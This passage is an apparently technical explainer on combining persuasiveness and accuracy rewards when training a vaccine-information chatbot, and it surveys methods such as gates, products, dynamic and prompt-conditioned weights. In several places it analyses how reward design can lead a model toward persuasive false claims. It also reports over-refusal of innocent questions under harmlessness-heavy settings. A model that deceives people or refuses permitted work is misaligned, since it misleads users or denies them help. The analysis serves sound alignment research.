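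*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tested a version of smooth Tchebycheff for language models that also works on averages. This version trains on a weighted sum, and after each batch it shifts weight towards the objective with the larger weighted gap between its average and its best score so far. With persuasion and accuracy, its target would be a mixture of A and C. The paper instead tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was trained to solve maths problems correctly, briefly and clearly. The model got 44% of its answers correct, compared with about 36% under fixed equal weights, but its replies were several times longer, so the compromise was different but not clearly better.

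### Gates and products

A *gated reward* counts persuasion only if the reply passes an accuracy check:

$$r=\begin{cases}P&\text{if } a\ge a_0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a pass mark of 0.85, A scores 4, B scores 5 and C scores 0, so the model learns B. This has nearly the same effect as a large fixed penalty on replies below a floor, but the developer doesn't have to choose the size of the penalty.

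A *product* of the two scores is less abrupt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used one to train GPT-5 to handle risky requests. One model scores each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety on the same scale, and the reward is helpfulness times safety. A reply with a serious violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a borderline reply keeps part of its reward. Replies that decline a request and offer a useful alternative also get credit for helpfulness.

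In a controlled comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for a similar model trained to either comply or refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older model's in 30%. These results concern helpfulness and safety, not persuasiveness and accuracy. They also don't show how much multiplying the two rewards contributed, because the new model learned from different example replies and Yuan and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on a weighted sum.

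Copying the formula directly would fail for the vaccine chatbot. Persuasion times accuracy is 3.8 for A, 4.4 for B and 7.0 for C, because a reply with 30% false claims still keeps 70% of its reward. Raising accuracy to a power k makes falsehoods more expensive, but B beats C only when k is above 3.03 and beats A only when k is below 2.92. Taking logarithms shows why no k works:

$$\log\big(P\,a^k\big)=\log P+k\log a$$

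Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards' logarithms, so it can also miss points in a dip, although it misses fewer. B would need a persuasion score of about 5.04 for some weighting of the product to select it, compared with more than 5.68 for an ordinary weighted sum.

The safety score in OpenAI's formula avoids this problem because it reaches zero well before a reply is entirely unsafe. The developer could likewise use an accuracy score that is 0 when 75% or fewer of a reply's claims are true, is 1 when at least 90% are true, and rises steadily in between. With this score, the products are 4 for A, 4.33 for B and 0 for C.

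Both formulas favour inaccurate replies when belief shift is negative. Suppose an honest reply makes a parent 2 points less willing to vaccinate. With a gate, that reply gets a reward of −2, while a reply that fails the accuracy check gets 0. With a plain product, the same 2-point loss gives a reward of −1.9 at an accuracy of 0.95 but −1.0 at 0.50. The developer can avoid this by shifting the persuasion score so that it is never negative. With a gate, the developer can instead give failing replies a lower reward than any passing reply can get.

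### When few replies pass

A gate gives the model very little to learn from if replies rarely pass it. Suppose training compares eight replies to each prompt, as GRPO can, and 1% of replies pass. In 92% of groups, every reply fails and gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. In another 7.5%, exactly one reply passes. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that reply gets the same boost whether its persuasion score is 4 or 10. Persuasion therefore affects training only when at least two replies pass, which happens in about 0.3% of groups. If 20% of replies pass, it happens in about half of groups.

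A developer can raise the pass rate beforehand by fine-tuning the model on accurate, persuasive examples, or start with a low pass mark and raise it as the model improves. Multiplying the two rewards also helps if accuracy is given a partial score, because a reply that nearly passes then scores differently from one that is mostly false.

A steady signal can still train the model in the wrong direction. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* proves that a small training step improves an objective if that objective's score has a positive covariance with the combined reward across the model's current replies. If the model uses A, B and C equally often, accuracy has a correlation of almost −1 with the plain product and 0.89 with the gate. Training on the plain product would therefore lower accuracy from the first step, while training on the gate would raise it.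 A developer can check the covariance on a batch of scored replies before training.

Passing the accuracy check can also require a change too large for the model to find gradually. In *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated city planners divide resources between competing needs. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until production exceeds five units. The trained planners often put resources into this objective but stopped short of the threshold, when they should have either passed it or put nothing in. A chatbot could get stuck in the same way if it dropped enough claims to become less persuasive but not enough to pass the accuracy check.

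Jiang and colleagues trained their own planners with smooth Tchebycheff. They consider it more robust than a weighted sum on frontiers that dip, but it still struggled on some that were also broken into separate pieces. Near a break, a slight change in the weights should produce a large change in behaviour, which is hard for a single model that has to handle every set of weights. A developer who trains for one compromise avoids that difficulty, but choosing slightly different weights near a break should still produce a very different model. The tasks where the method struggled also had sparse rewards, so the results don't show how much the shape of the frontier contributed.

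### When the two rewards cancel out

Any formula that combines two scores into one number loses information about how much each score contributed. Suppose a reply is 2 standard deviations above average on accuracy and 1.8 below average on persuasion. The sum is 0.2, the same as for a reply that is 0.1 above average on both. Training then reinforces both replies equally weakly, even though the first contains much more information about how to be accurate.

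*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* measured this effect in simulated control tasks using PPO, an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an action. Combining the rewards early removed 60% to 65% of the total size of the learning signal, and the objectives pushed the model's parameters in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. The paper proposes applying PPO's limit to each objective separately and then combining the updates. A single model meant to follow many different weights also tended to behave much the same for all of them.

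Some cancellation is correct, since a reply that gains on one objective and loses on the other may be no better overall. The new method provides stronger evidence, because it found better frontiers while still using a weighted sum. Fixed weights could therefore have reached at least some of the compromises that earlier methods missed, but the training failed to find them. A non-linear reward such as a gate or a product would not fix this by itself, because PPO would still receive a single number.

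### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues tried two forms of dynamic reward weighting for language models. The one described earlier rescales the whole reward and leaves the relative weights alone. The other changes the weights themselves. After each batch, it computes the direction g_i in which each objective would push the model's parameters, then updates that objective's weight:

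$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k}},\qquad I_i=g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k$$

Here η is a step size. An objective gains weight if its push is strong and agrees with the pushes from the others. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, starting from equal weights, with three reinforcement-learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Weights | Correct | Length in tokens | Clarity |
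|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Dynamic | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Dynamic | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed, equal | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Dynamic | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The dynamic runs also reached their best results about 6 training steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

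As with the rescaled reward, these gains seem to come from better training rather than from new compromises between the objectives, since the dynamic runs did at least as well as the equal-weight runs on all three measures. The weight on brevity also fell from a third to about 0.2, below the lowest fixed weight that Lu and colleagues tried (0.25). A run with the weights fixed at their final values would show whether the gains came from changing the weights during training or just from the final weights.

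A more general reason for doubt is that if the weights settle and the model stops changing, the weighted gradients of the two rewards must cancel out. Ordinary training with those weights fixed would therefore not push the model away from that point either. Dynamic weights may make such a point easier to reach. They could end in a dip, but only by getting stuck there, since nothing in the update rule steers the model toward one.

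Dynamic weighting also helps less when the objectives conflict. Lu and colleagues report limited gains for two other models, from the Ministral and Llama families, that became less accurate whenever their replies got shorter. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, by the same lead researcher, later compared dynamic weights with fixed equal weights on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over three runs each, 36.1% of answers were correct with dynamic weights and 35.9% with fixed ones. On a different small model, correctness fell well below its peak with fixed weights but not with dynamic ones, so dynamic weighting can prevent some training failures.

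Persuasion and accuracy conflict within a single reply, so they are closer to the cases where dynamic weighting helped least. The update rule also has no accuracy target. If persuasion produced the stronger push, its weight could rise while accuracy's fell, and the model could drift towards C. A developer who wants B for every parent would do better with a gate or a per-reply Tchebycheff reward, after fine-tuning the model on enough B-style replies that it produces some for the reward to reinforce.

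## Policies that take the trade-off as an input

Combining the rewards with a gate, a product or a weighted sum fixes one trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy per training run, so a charity that finds its chatbot not persuasive enough has to train it again. A *weight-conditioned policy* takes the reward weights as an input, so the developer can change them after training.

### The training loop

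It helps to put both scores on one scale. Let persuasion run from 0 (style A's 4 points) to 1 (style C's 10), and accuracy from 0 (C's 0.70) to 1 (A's 0.95). A then scores 0 for persuasion and 1 for accuracy, C scores 1 and 0, and B scores 0.17 and 0.72. With w as the weight on persuasion, one round of training goes like this:

1. The program draws a weight at random, say w = 0.3.
2. It adds a line such as "Be 30% persuasive, 70% accurate" to the parent's question.
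3. The model writes a reply, and the two scorers rate it.
4. The reply earns 0.3 times its persuasion score plus 0.7 times its accuracy score.
5. The reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the model, and the next conversation gets a new weight.

Training therefore maximises an average over weights as well as replies:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[\,w\,P(x,y)+(1-w)\,a(x,y)\,\big]$$

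The model earns more if its replies depend on the added line. An A reply earns 0.7 when w is 0.3 but only 0.2 when w is 0.8. If all weights are equally likely, a model that always uses A or always uses C earns 0.5 on average, while one that switches from A to C at w = 0.5 earns 0.75.

### Weights in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, used supervised fine-tuning to train a model that takes the trade-off as an input. Each training prompt included the reply's scores, and the model learned to imitate the reply, so that a user could later ask for particular scores. To accept weights instead, the method needs a rule that turns them into target scores. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise this rule in *ParetoHqD*. With two objectives, the rule sets the target for any objective weighted above one half to the highest score in the data, and only the other target varies.

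In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), Lee, Cho and Park presented MAESTRO, a reinforcement learning method that starts each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a short description of each goal. They mainly studied which weights to draw during training. They first tried three fixed distributions: one that favoured extreme weights, one that favoured balanced weights and one that favoured neither. The one that favoured balanced weights worked best of the three for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but worst for humour against helpfulness, where the model hardly responded to the weights.

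The three-style example suggests one reason. Under Lee and colleagues' distributions, a model that switches between A and C gets a higher reward than one that ignores the weights. The difference is 0.32 if most of the weights drawn are extreme, 0.25 if all weights are equally likely, and only 0.12 if most are balanced.

MAESTRO adjusts the distribution as training goes on. Before each update to the model, it samples eight replies at random weights and shifts future draws towards weights that earned less. Each objective i has a parameter α_i, and a larger α_i means that the program tends to draw larger weights on that objective. The update is

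$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i},\qquad g_i=\text{average of }(R_j-\bar R)\big(\log w_{j,i}-\mathbb{E}[\log w_i]\big)$$

where R_j is the weighted score of reply j, R̄ is the average over the batch and η is a step size. If replies with unusually large weights on accuracy score below average, g for accuracy is negative, its α rises, and the program draws such weights more often.

Favouring low-scoring weights helps prevent gains elsewhere from hiding poor results at those weights. Suppose a change to the model raises its score by 0.1 at 90% of weights and lowers it by 0.1 at the other 10%, where it already scored worst. The average rises by 0.08, so ordinary training would accept the change. But some weights score low because their best possible score is low. In the three-style example, the best possible score is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 in the middle, so MAESTRO would favour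 the middle even if the model already achieved the best possible score at every weight.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with several methods and tested each at 11 pairs of weights. The table gives averages over five runs for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful requests. *Hypervolume* is the area of the chart, measured from a fixed poor outcome, where at least one of a method's outcomes is better on both measures. The third column gives each method's lowest weighted score across the 11 pairs.

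| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 settings took 102 GPU hours, or about nine per model, so MAESTRO covered all of them in roughly the GPU time needed to train one. It also matched or beat the separate models, so some of those runs probably did not reach the best policy for their weights. MAESTRO stayed ahead when the researchers rescored the same replies with reward models not used in training, while Rewards-in-Context did much worse.

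In one example, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed some. With equal weights, it added advice about laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. On another dataset, settings that favoured harmlessness made models refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model scored refusals highly.

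*One Model for All* (April 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt, but adds a penalty to the weighted-sum training objective when the model's average scores stray too far from the requested weights. If the prompt requests 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the average scores should be close to those values. At each step, the algorithm adjusts how much the weighted sum and the penalty count, with the aim of improving both. Low-memory training methods let the researchers fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single workstation GPU.

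For harmlessness and helpfulness, the new model's hypervolume was 10.22, compared with 9.26 for Rewards-in-Context, 9.05 for separately trained models and 8.91 for Rewarded Soups. The comparison with the separate models is somewhat unfair, because there were only five of them, the new model had 11 settings, and adding outcomes cannot lower the hypervolume. The order of the outcomes is better evidence. It matched the order of the requested weights exactly, both for this pair of goals and for humour and helpfulness, whereas some of the outcomes from Rewards-in-Context were out of order.

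The penalty doesn't steer a model towards B if the model can mix styles. Suppose the request is 0.2 for persuasion and 0.8 for accuracy. A model that uses A in 80% of conversations and C in the other 20% matches those values exactly on average, so it incurs no penalty, and its weighted sum is 0.68, compared with 0.61 for B. A penalty on each reply's distance from the request would favour B, if it had enough weight. It would also be better to penalise only shortfalls, since the current formula penalises a model for exceeding the request too.

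### Weights in the parameters

A developer can also build the weights into the model itself. Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps several versions of some of the model's parameters and blends them according to the requested weights:

$$\theta_w=\theta_0+\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

Here θ_0 is the starting set of parameters and Δ_i is a learned adjustment for objective i. The algorithm draws new objective weights throughout training, so it trains the blends as well as the extremes. Zhong and colleagues' Panacea uses the weights as scaling factors inside small added layers.

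*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared setting a risk level, rather than a weight, in the prompt with setting it in the parameters. At a risk level of 0.2, training raises the average score of the worst fifth of replies, and at 1 it raises the average of all replies. The parameter version controlled behaviour more reliably and added only about 1% to the number of parameters. Most of these tests used a model with 70 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the model in the MAESTRO experiments, and larger models may follow settings in the prompt better.

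### Combining models that already exist

*Rewarded Soups* (2023) trains one model for each objective from the same starting model, then averages the models' parameters in the requested proportions. This avoids training on mixed reward weights. Bone Soups, a later version, trains the models to be averaged on uneven combinations of the rewards instead of on one reward each.

Averaging models' parameters is different from using each model in a share of conversations. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two parameters. One model has 1 and 1, and the other has −1 and −1. Both give a product of 1, so they behave identically, but the averaged model has 0 and 0, which gives a product of 0. Training both models from the same starting model makes such failures less likely. In Lee and colleagues' tests, though, Bone Soups lost much of its range at some settings, including the one its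 developers recommended.

The averaged model could also be better than the one a weighted sum would select. If a single parameter moved every reply from style A through B to C, averaging the accuracy model and the persuasion model might give B for every parent. Averaging is not guaranteed to do better or worse, so the developer has to test the averaged models. This takes fairly little compute because it requires no further training.

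The models' output probabilities are easier to combine in a predictable way. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. A model trained on one reward gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref e^{r_i/β}. Raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

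$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big)$$

when the weights add up to 1. This is the best policy for the weighted sum, and it needs no new training. For example, take a starting model that uses the three styles equally often, with β = 0.2 on the rescaled scores:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for persuasion | 0.7% | 1.5% | 97.8% |
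| Trained only for accuracy | 79.8% | 19.7% | 0.5% |
| Each model in half of conversations | 40.2% | 10.6% | 49.2% |
| Probabilities multiplied, equal weights | 36.3% | 27.4% | 36.3% |

Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives B a larger share than using the models in turn, because each model gives B a higher probability than its least likely style. But B still isn't the most common style, because multiplying produces the same policy that weighted-sum training would.

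In practice, the program multiplies the models' probabilities for each next word. This only approximates the formula for complete replies, and it requires running every model at once. When Shi and colleagues weighted three objectives equally, this method earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. They also proved that, with the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a given set of objective weights may not be among the averaged models.

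### What the setting can reach

Conditioning lets one training run cover many weights, but it doesn't change which policy is best at each weight. In the three-style example, a perfectly trained model uses A when w is below 0.5 and C when w is above 0.5, and B is never the best style. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit for MAESTRO. Their guarantee covers only outcomes that are best under some weighting, and they note that these outcomes make up the whole frontier only if the available policies include all mixtures.

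A weight-conditioned model makes mixtures easier to run because the developer needs one model instead of two. To get an average accuracy of 0.88, the developer can use a low w in 72% of conversations and a high w in the rest. Some parents would still get C, though.

To give every parent B, the developer can replace the weight with an accuracy floor. In each round, the program draws a floor, states it in the prompt and rewards persuasion only if the reply meets it. The best style is C for floors up to 0.70, B from there to 0.88, and A from there to 0.95. If the program draws floors evenly between 0.70 and 0.95, B is the best style 72% of the time. Above 0.95, none of the three styles can earn a reward, so the developer could give a small one for admitting that no reliable answer is available.

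The accuracy floor has to apply to each reply. With a floor on average accuracy, the best policy is again a mixture of A and C. Without a KL penalty, the multiplier would also be 24 for every floor between 0.70 and 0.95, so it wouldn't determine which mixture to use, and the prompt would have to include the floor itself.

The closest published examples concern other goals. Rewards-in-Context accepts target scores, so with suitable data a developer could set targets of 5 for persuasion and 0.88 for accuracy. The model would then imitate replies in style B, whether or not a weighting would select them. The restriction to replies that a weighting would select comes from the method's rule for turning weights into targets, which its developers derived from a weighted sum. Controllable Preference Optimization, another method from 2024, also states a desired level of each objective in the prompt.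 Both methods depend on training data to show what a reply at the requested level looks like, and the data may contain no examples that combine C's persuasion with A's accuracy.

Gu and colleagues select training examples by their distance from a line instead of by total score. The line runs from the ideal outcome, which has the best score on both objectives, towards a point set by the requested weights. They fine-tune a model on the high-quality replies closest to this line. For weights of 0.2 on persuasion and 0.8 on accuracy, B is 0.07 from the line, A is 0.24 away and C is 0.97 away, so the method would select B, whereas a weighted sum would select A. Gu and colleagues train a separate model for each set of weights, but a developer could put the weights in the prompts and train one model on all the selected examples.

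A risk level like the one Liu and colleagues use comes close to setting a standard for every reply, but it can't select B if the underlying reward is a weighted sum. At λ = 24, A and C both have higher totals than B, so even the worst replies in a mixture of A and C score higher than B. Setting a minimum accuracy for the worst replies would work better. If the least accurate fifth of replies must have an average accuracy of at least 0.85, the best policy uses B in about 97% of conversations and C in the rest, for a persuasion of 5.17.

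For persuasion, the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues would be a natural starting point. The researchers could replace its fixed penalty with a maximum number of invented claims, stated in the prompt and varied from game to game, and give no reward to a prosecutor who exceeded it. If the model followed the limit, one run would show how much each extra invention adds to persuasiveness.

### Evenly spaced settings, bunched outcomes

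Equal steps in the weights don't generally produce equal steps in behaviour. Suppose the starting model uses only A and C, equally often, and the KL penalty has a strength of β = 0.05 on the rescaled scores. The best policy then uses C in a share of conversations equal to

$$q(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}$$

This share is 1.8% at w = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 98.2% at 0.6. If a charity tried the 11 weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the policy would use one style or the other at least 98% of the time at ten of them. Training has the same problem, because only a tenth of weights drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 fall between 0.45 and 0.55, where about three quarters of the change in the share happens.

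Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) give an example from safety training in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. When they asked whether it was wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the reply at equal weights was almost the same as the reply with all the weight on one goal, but the reply at weights of 0.70 and 0.30 was clearly different.

*SURF* (May 2026) corrects the spacing. It measures how far the outcome travels along the frontier as the weight rises from 0 to w, then divides by the frontier's total length. This gives a curve Φ(w) that rises from 0 to 1. To get points at equal distances, the developer reads the curve backwards:

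$$w_n=\Phi^{-1}(n/N),\qquad n=0,1,\dots,N$$

In the example, the frontier is a straight line, so Φ(w) is almost exactly q(w). Placing outcomes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from A to C requires weights of 0.473, 0.5 and 0.527.

The curve usually isn't known in advance. *SURF* starts with a set of weights, finds a policy for each and estimates the curve by adding up the distances between neighbouring outcomes. It uses the estimate to choose better weights, then repeats the process, starting each new search from the policies it already has. Under certain conditions, the error shrinks quickly to a minimum that depends on the number of weights, and doubling that number cuts the minimum to about a quarter. In tests that included language models, *SURF* spaced outcomes more evenly than the methods it was compared with.

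A developer may be able to correct a conditioned model's labels without retraining it, by measuring the model at many settings and relabeling each one by its position along the frontier or its measured accuracy. "Average accuracy 0.88" would mean more to a health agency than "49% persuasive". The developer should rescale the two scores before measuring distances along a curved frontier, so that the score with larger numbers doesn't dominate. New labels can't fill a real gap, though, such as the jump from A to C when there is no KL penalty.

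### When the setting has no effect

A conditioned model may learn one safe compromise and use it at every setting. Lee and colleagues saw something like this when they tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, a 2025 method that also puts weights in the prompt. MO-ODPO samples two replies and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. After four passes through the data, different weights still gave very similar outcomes. The original experiments had produced a wide range of outcomes, but with a larger model and more training.

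A model can learn to ignore the weight w because one reply in a training pair is often better at every weight. If one reply scores 6 for persuasion and 0.90 for accuracy, and the other scores 5 and 0.85, the comparison gives the model no reason to behave differently as w changes. Only pairs in which each reply is better on one objective give it a reason. A developer could get more of these pairs by sampling one reply at a low w and the other at a high w, as long as the starting model already responds to w at least a little.

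*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which studied simulated control tasks, adds a penalty for behaving too similarly at different weights:

$$\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid w)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid w')\big)-c\,\lVert w-w'\rVert_1\Big)^2$$

Here w and w′ are two nearby sets of weights, and c sets how quickly behaviour should change between them. The penalty discourages the model from ignoring the weights, but it also assumes that behaviour should change at a constant rate. In the three-style example without a KL penalty, A is the best policy at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.3, so this penalty would push the model away from the best policy. For persuasion and accuracy, a developer should probably keep the penalty weak and remove it near the end of training.

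The KL penalty can also weaken the effect of the setting. Some of the model's behaviour may not respond to the weights. Averaged over many draws of the weights, each of the two rewards then counts for half as much as it would in a model trained for that reward alone, while the KL penalty stays the same. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the penalty's strength by the number of objectives. This gave better results in their tests, but it also let the model move further from its starting point, which may explain part of the gain.

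Sometimes the objectives conflict so little that changing the setting barely affects the output. For summarising posts, Lee and colleagues used a faithfulness score and a general quality score that ranked replies almost independently of each other. MAESTRO gave nearly the same summaries at every setting, and separately trained models differed only slightly. If false claims contribute little to belief shift, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, a persuasion setting might also have little effect. A developer can check whether a small effect is a training failure by training two separate models, one for each extreme setting. If their outputs differ much more than the conditioned model's outputs at those settings, the conditioned model isn't following its setting.

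### Settings that training did not cover

A model trained on a few settings often handles the ones between them well. *One Model for All* tested its model on four random sets of weights not used in training. The outcomes still followed the requested weights, with no obvious loss of quality. Liu and colleagues trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested the levels halfway between. On a safety task, the conditioned model scored about 8.5 to 9.2, within 0.04 of separate models trained for those levels. Blending the outputs of the two nearest fixed-level models scored lower, between 7.2 and 8.5.

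They also proved that the loss at settings between the trained ones is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the largest loss at a trained setting, h is the largest gap between neighbouring trained settings, and L limits how quickly scores can change as the setting changes. This bound applies only to scores, so it doesn't guarantee how the model behaves. At w = 0.5, A and C have equal weighted scores, so a model could satisfy a similar guarantee for weights and still send the wrong one. A developer should measure accuracy separately at the settings people will use.

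Settings outside the trained range are riskier. When Shi and colleagues combined two models and lowered the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. They had never trained a model to be harmful, but a model that has learned what makes replies harmless can be used to steer away from harmless replies. A negative weight on accuracy might favour false claims in the same way.

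### Who controls the setting

Even within the normal range, someone has to choose how much accuracy to give up. A campaign worker who is behind on a donation target could move the setting all the way to persuasion, and the model would then put persuasion ahead of accuracy, as it was trained to do. If the weights are ordinary text in the prompt, a listener or client might also override them by adding a similar line. The developer can set the weights on the server, reject values outside an approved range and keep a record of changes, but anyone with a copy of the model can bypass these controls.

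It is safer not to train the model on unacceptable settings, but with a weighted sum this may leave few policies to choose from. To exclude C in the three-style example, the developer would have to keep w below 0.5, and A would then be the best policy at every remaining setting. With a per-reply floor between 0.85 and 0.95, the model never earns a reward for C, and the developer can still choose between B and A. The accuracy filter from reranking can then remove replies that fall below the floor.

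### Keeping a few separate models

A developer may need only a few policies instead of a continuous setting. Kim and colleagues look for a small *portfolio* that includes a nearly optimal policy for every set of weights. Their algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of possible weights and finds the best policy for a few of them. It then works out which other weights those policies already cover, and searches for another policy only where there may be a large gap. Finally, it removes any policy that the others make unnecessary.

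PALM can rule out large gaps without training because the best possible weighted score is a convex function of the weights. Between two tested weights, it can't be higher than the straight line joining their best scores. In the three-style example, the best score is 1 at both w = 0 and w = 1, so it could be as high as 1 at w = 0.5, where A and C each score only 0.5. PALM therefore runs a search at w = 0.5 and finds that the best possible score there is 0.5. At w = 0.25, the best score can then be at most 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5, and A already achieves that. Three searches are enough to show that either A or C achieves the best possible score at every weight. The portfolio leaves out B because the guarantee concerns only weighted scores.

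Small portfolios worked well in the experiments. For two safety objectives, PALM started with a grid of 25 sets of weights, found policies for eight and kept four. For helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it started with 61 sets, found policies for 14 and kept six. Its portfolios generally came closer to the best possible score than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, but they took more searches to find. Some of the policies were separately fine-tuned models, and others were settings for combining models' output probabilities.

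Training one conditioned model takes less compute than training a portfolio of separate models. At about nine GPU hours per run, as in the MAESTRO experiment, eight separate runs would take 74 hours instead of nine. But each model in a portfolio can have its own reward and KL penalty, and a portfolio avoids the risk that a conditioned model may ignore its setting. A small set of models is also easier to check. Fact-checkers can review 400 replies from each of three models, while a continuous setting always leaves values that nobody has tested.

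The two approaches work well together. A charity could train one conditioned model to explore the trade-off, then choose a few settings and have people test only those. The models in the final set don't all have to come from a weighted sum. If the charity wants B as an option, it can train one more model with a per-reply accuracy floor and add it.
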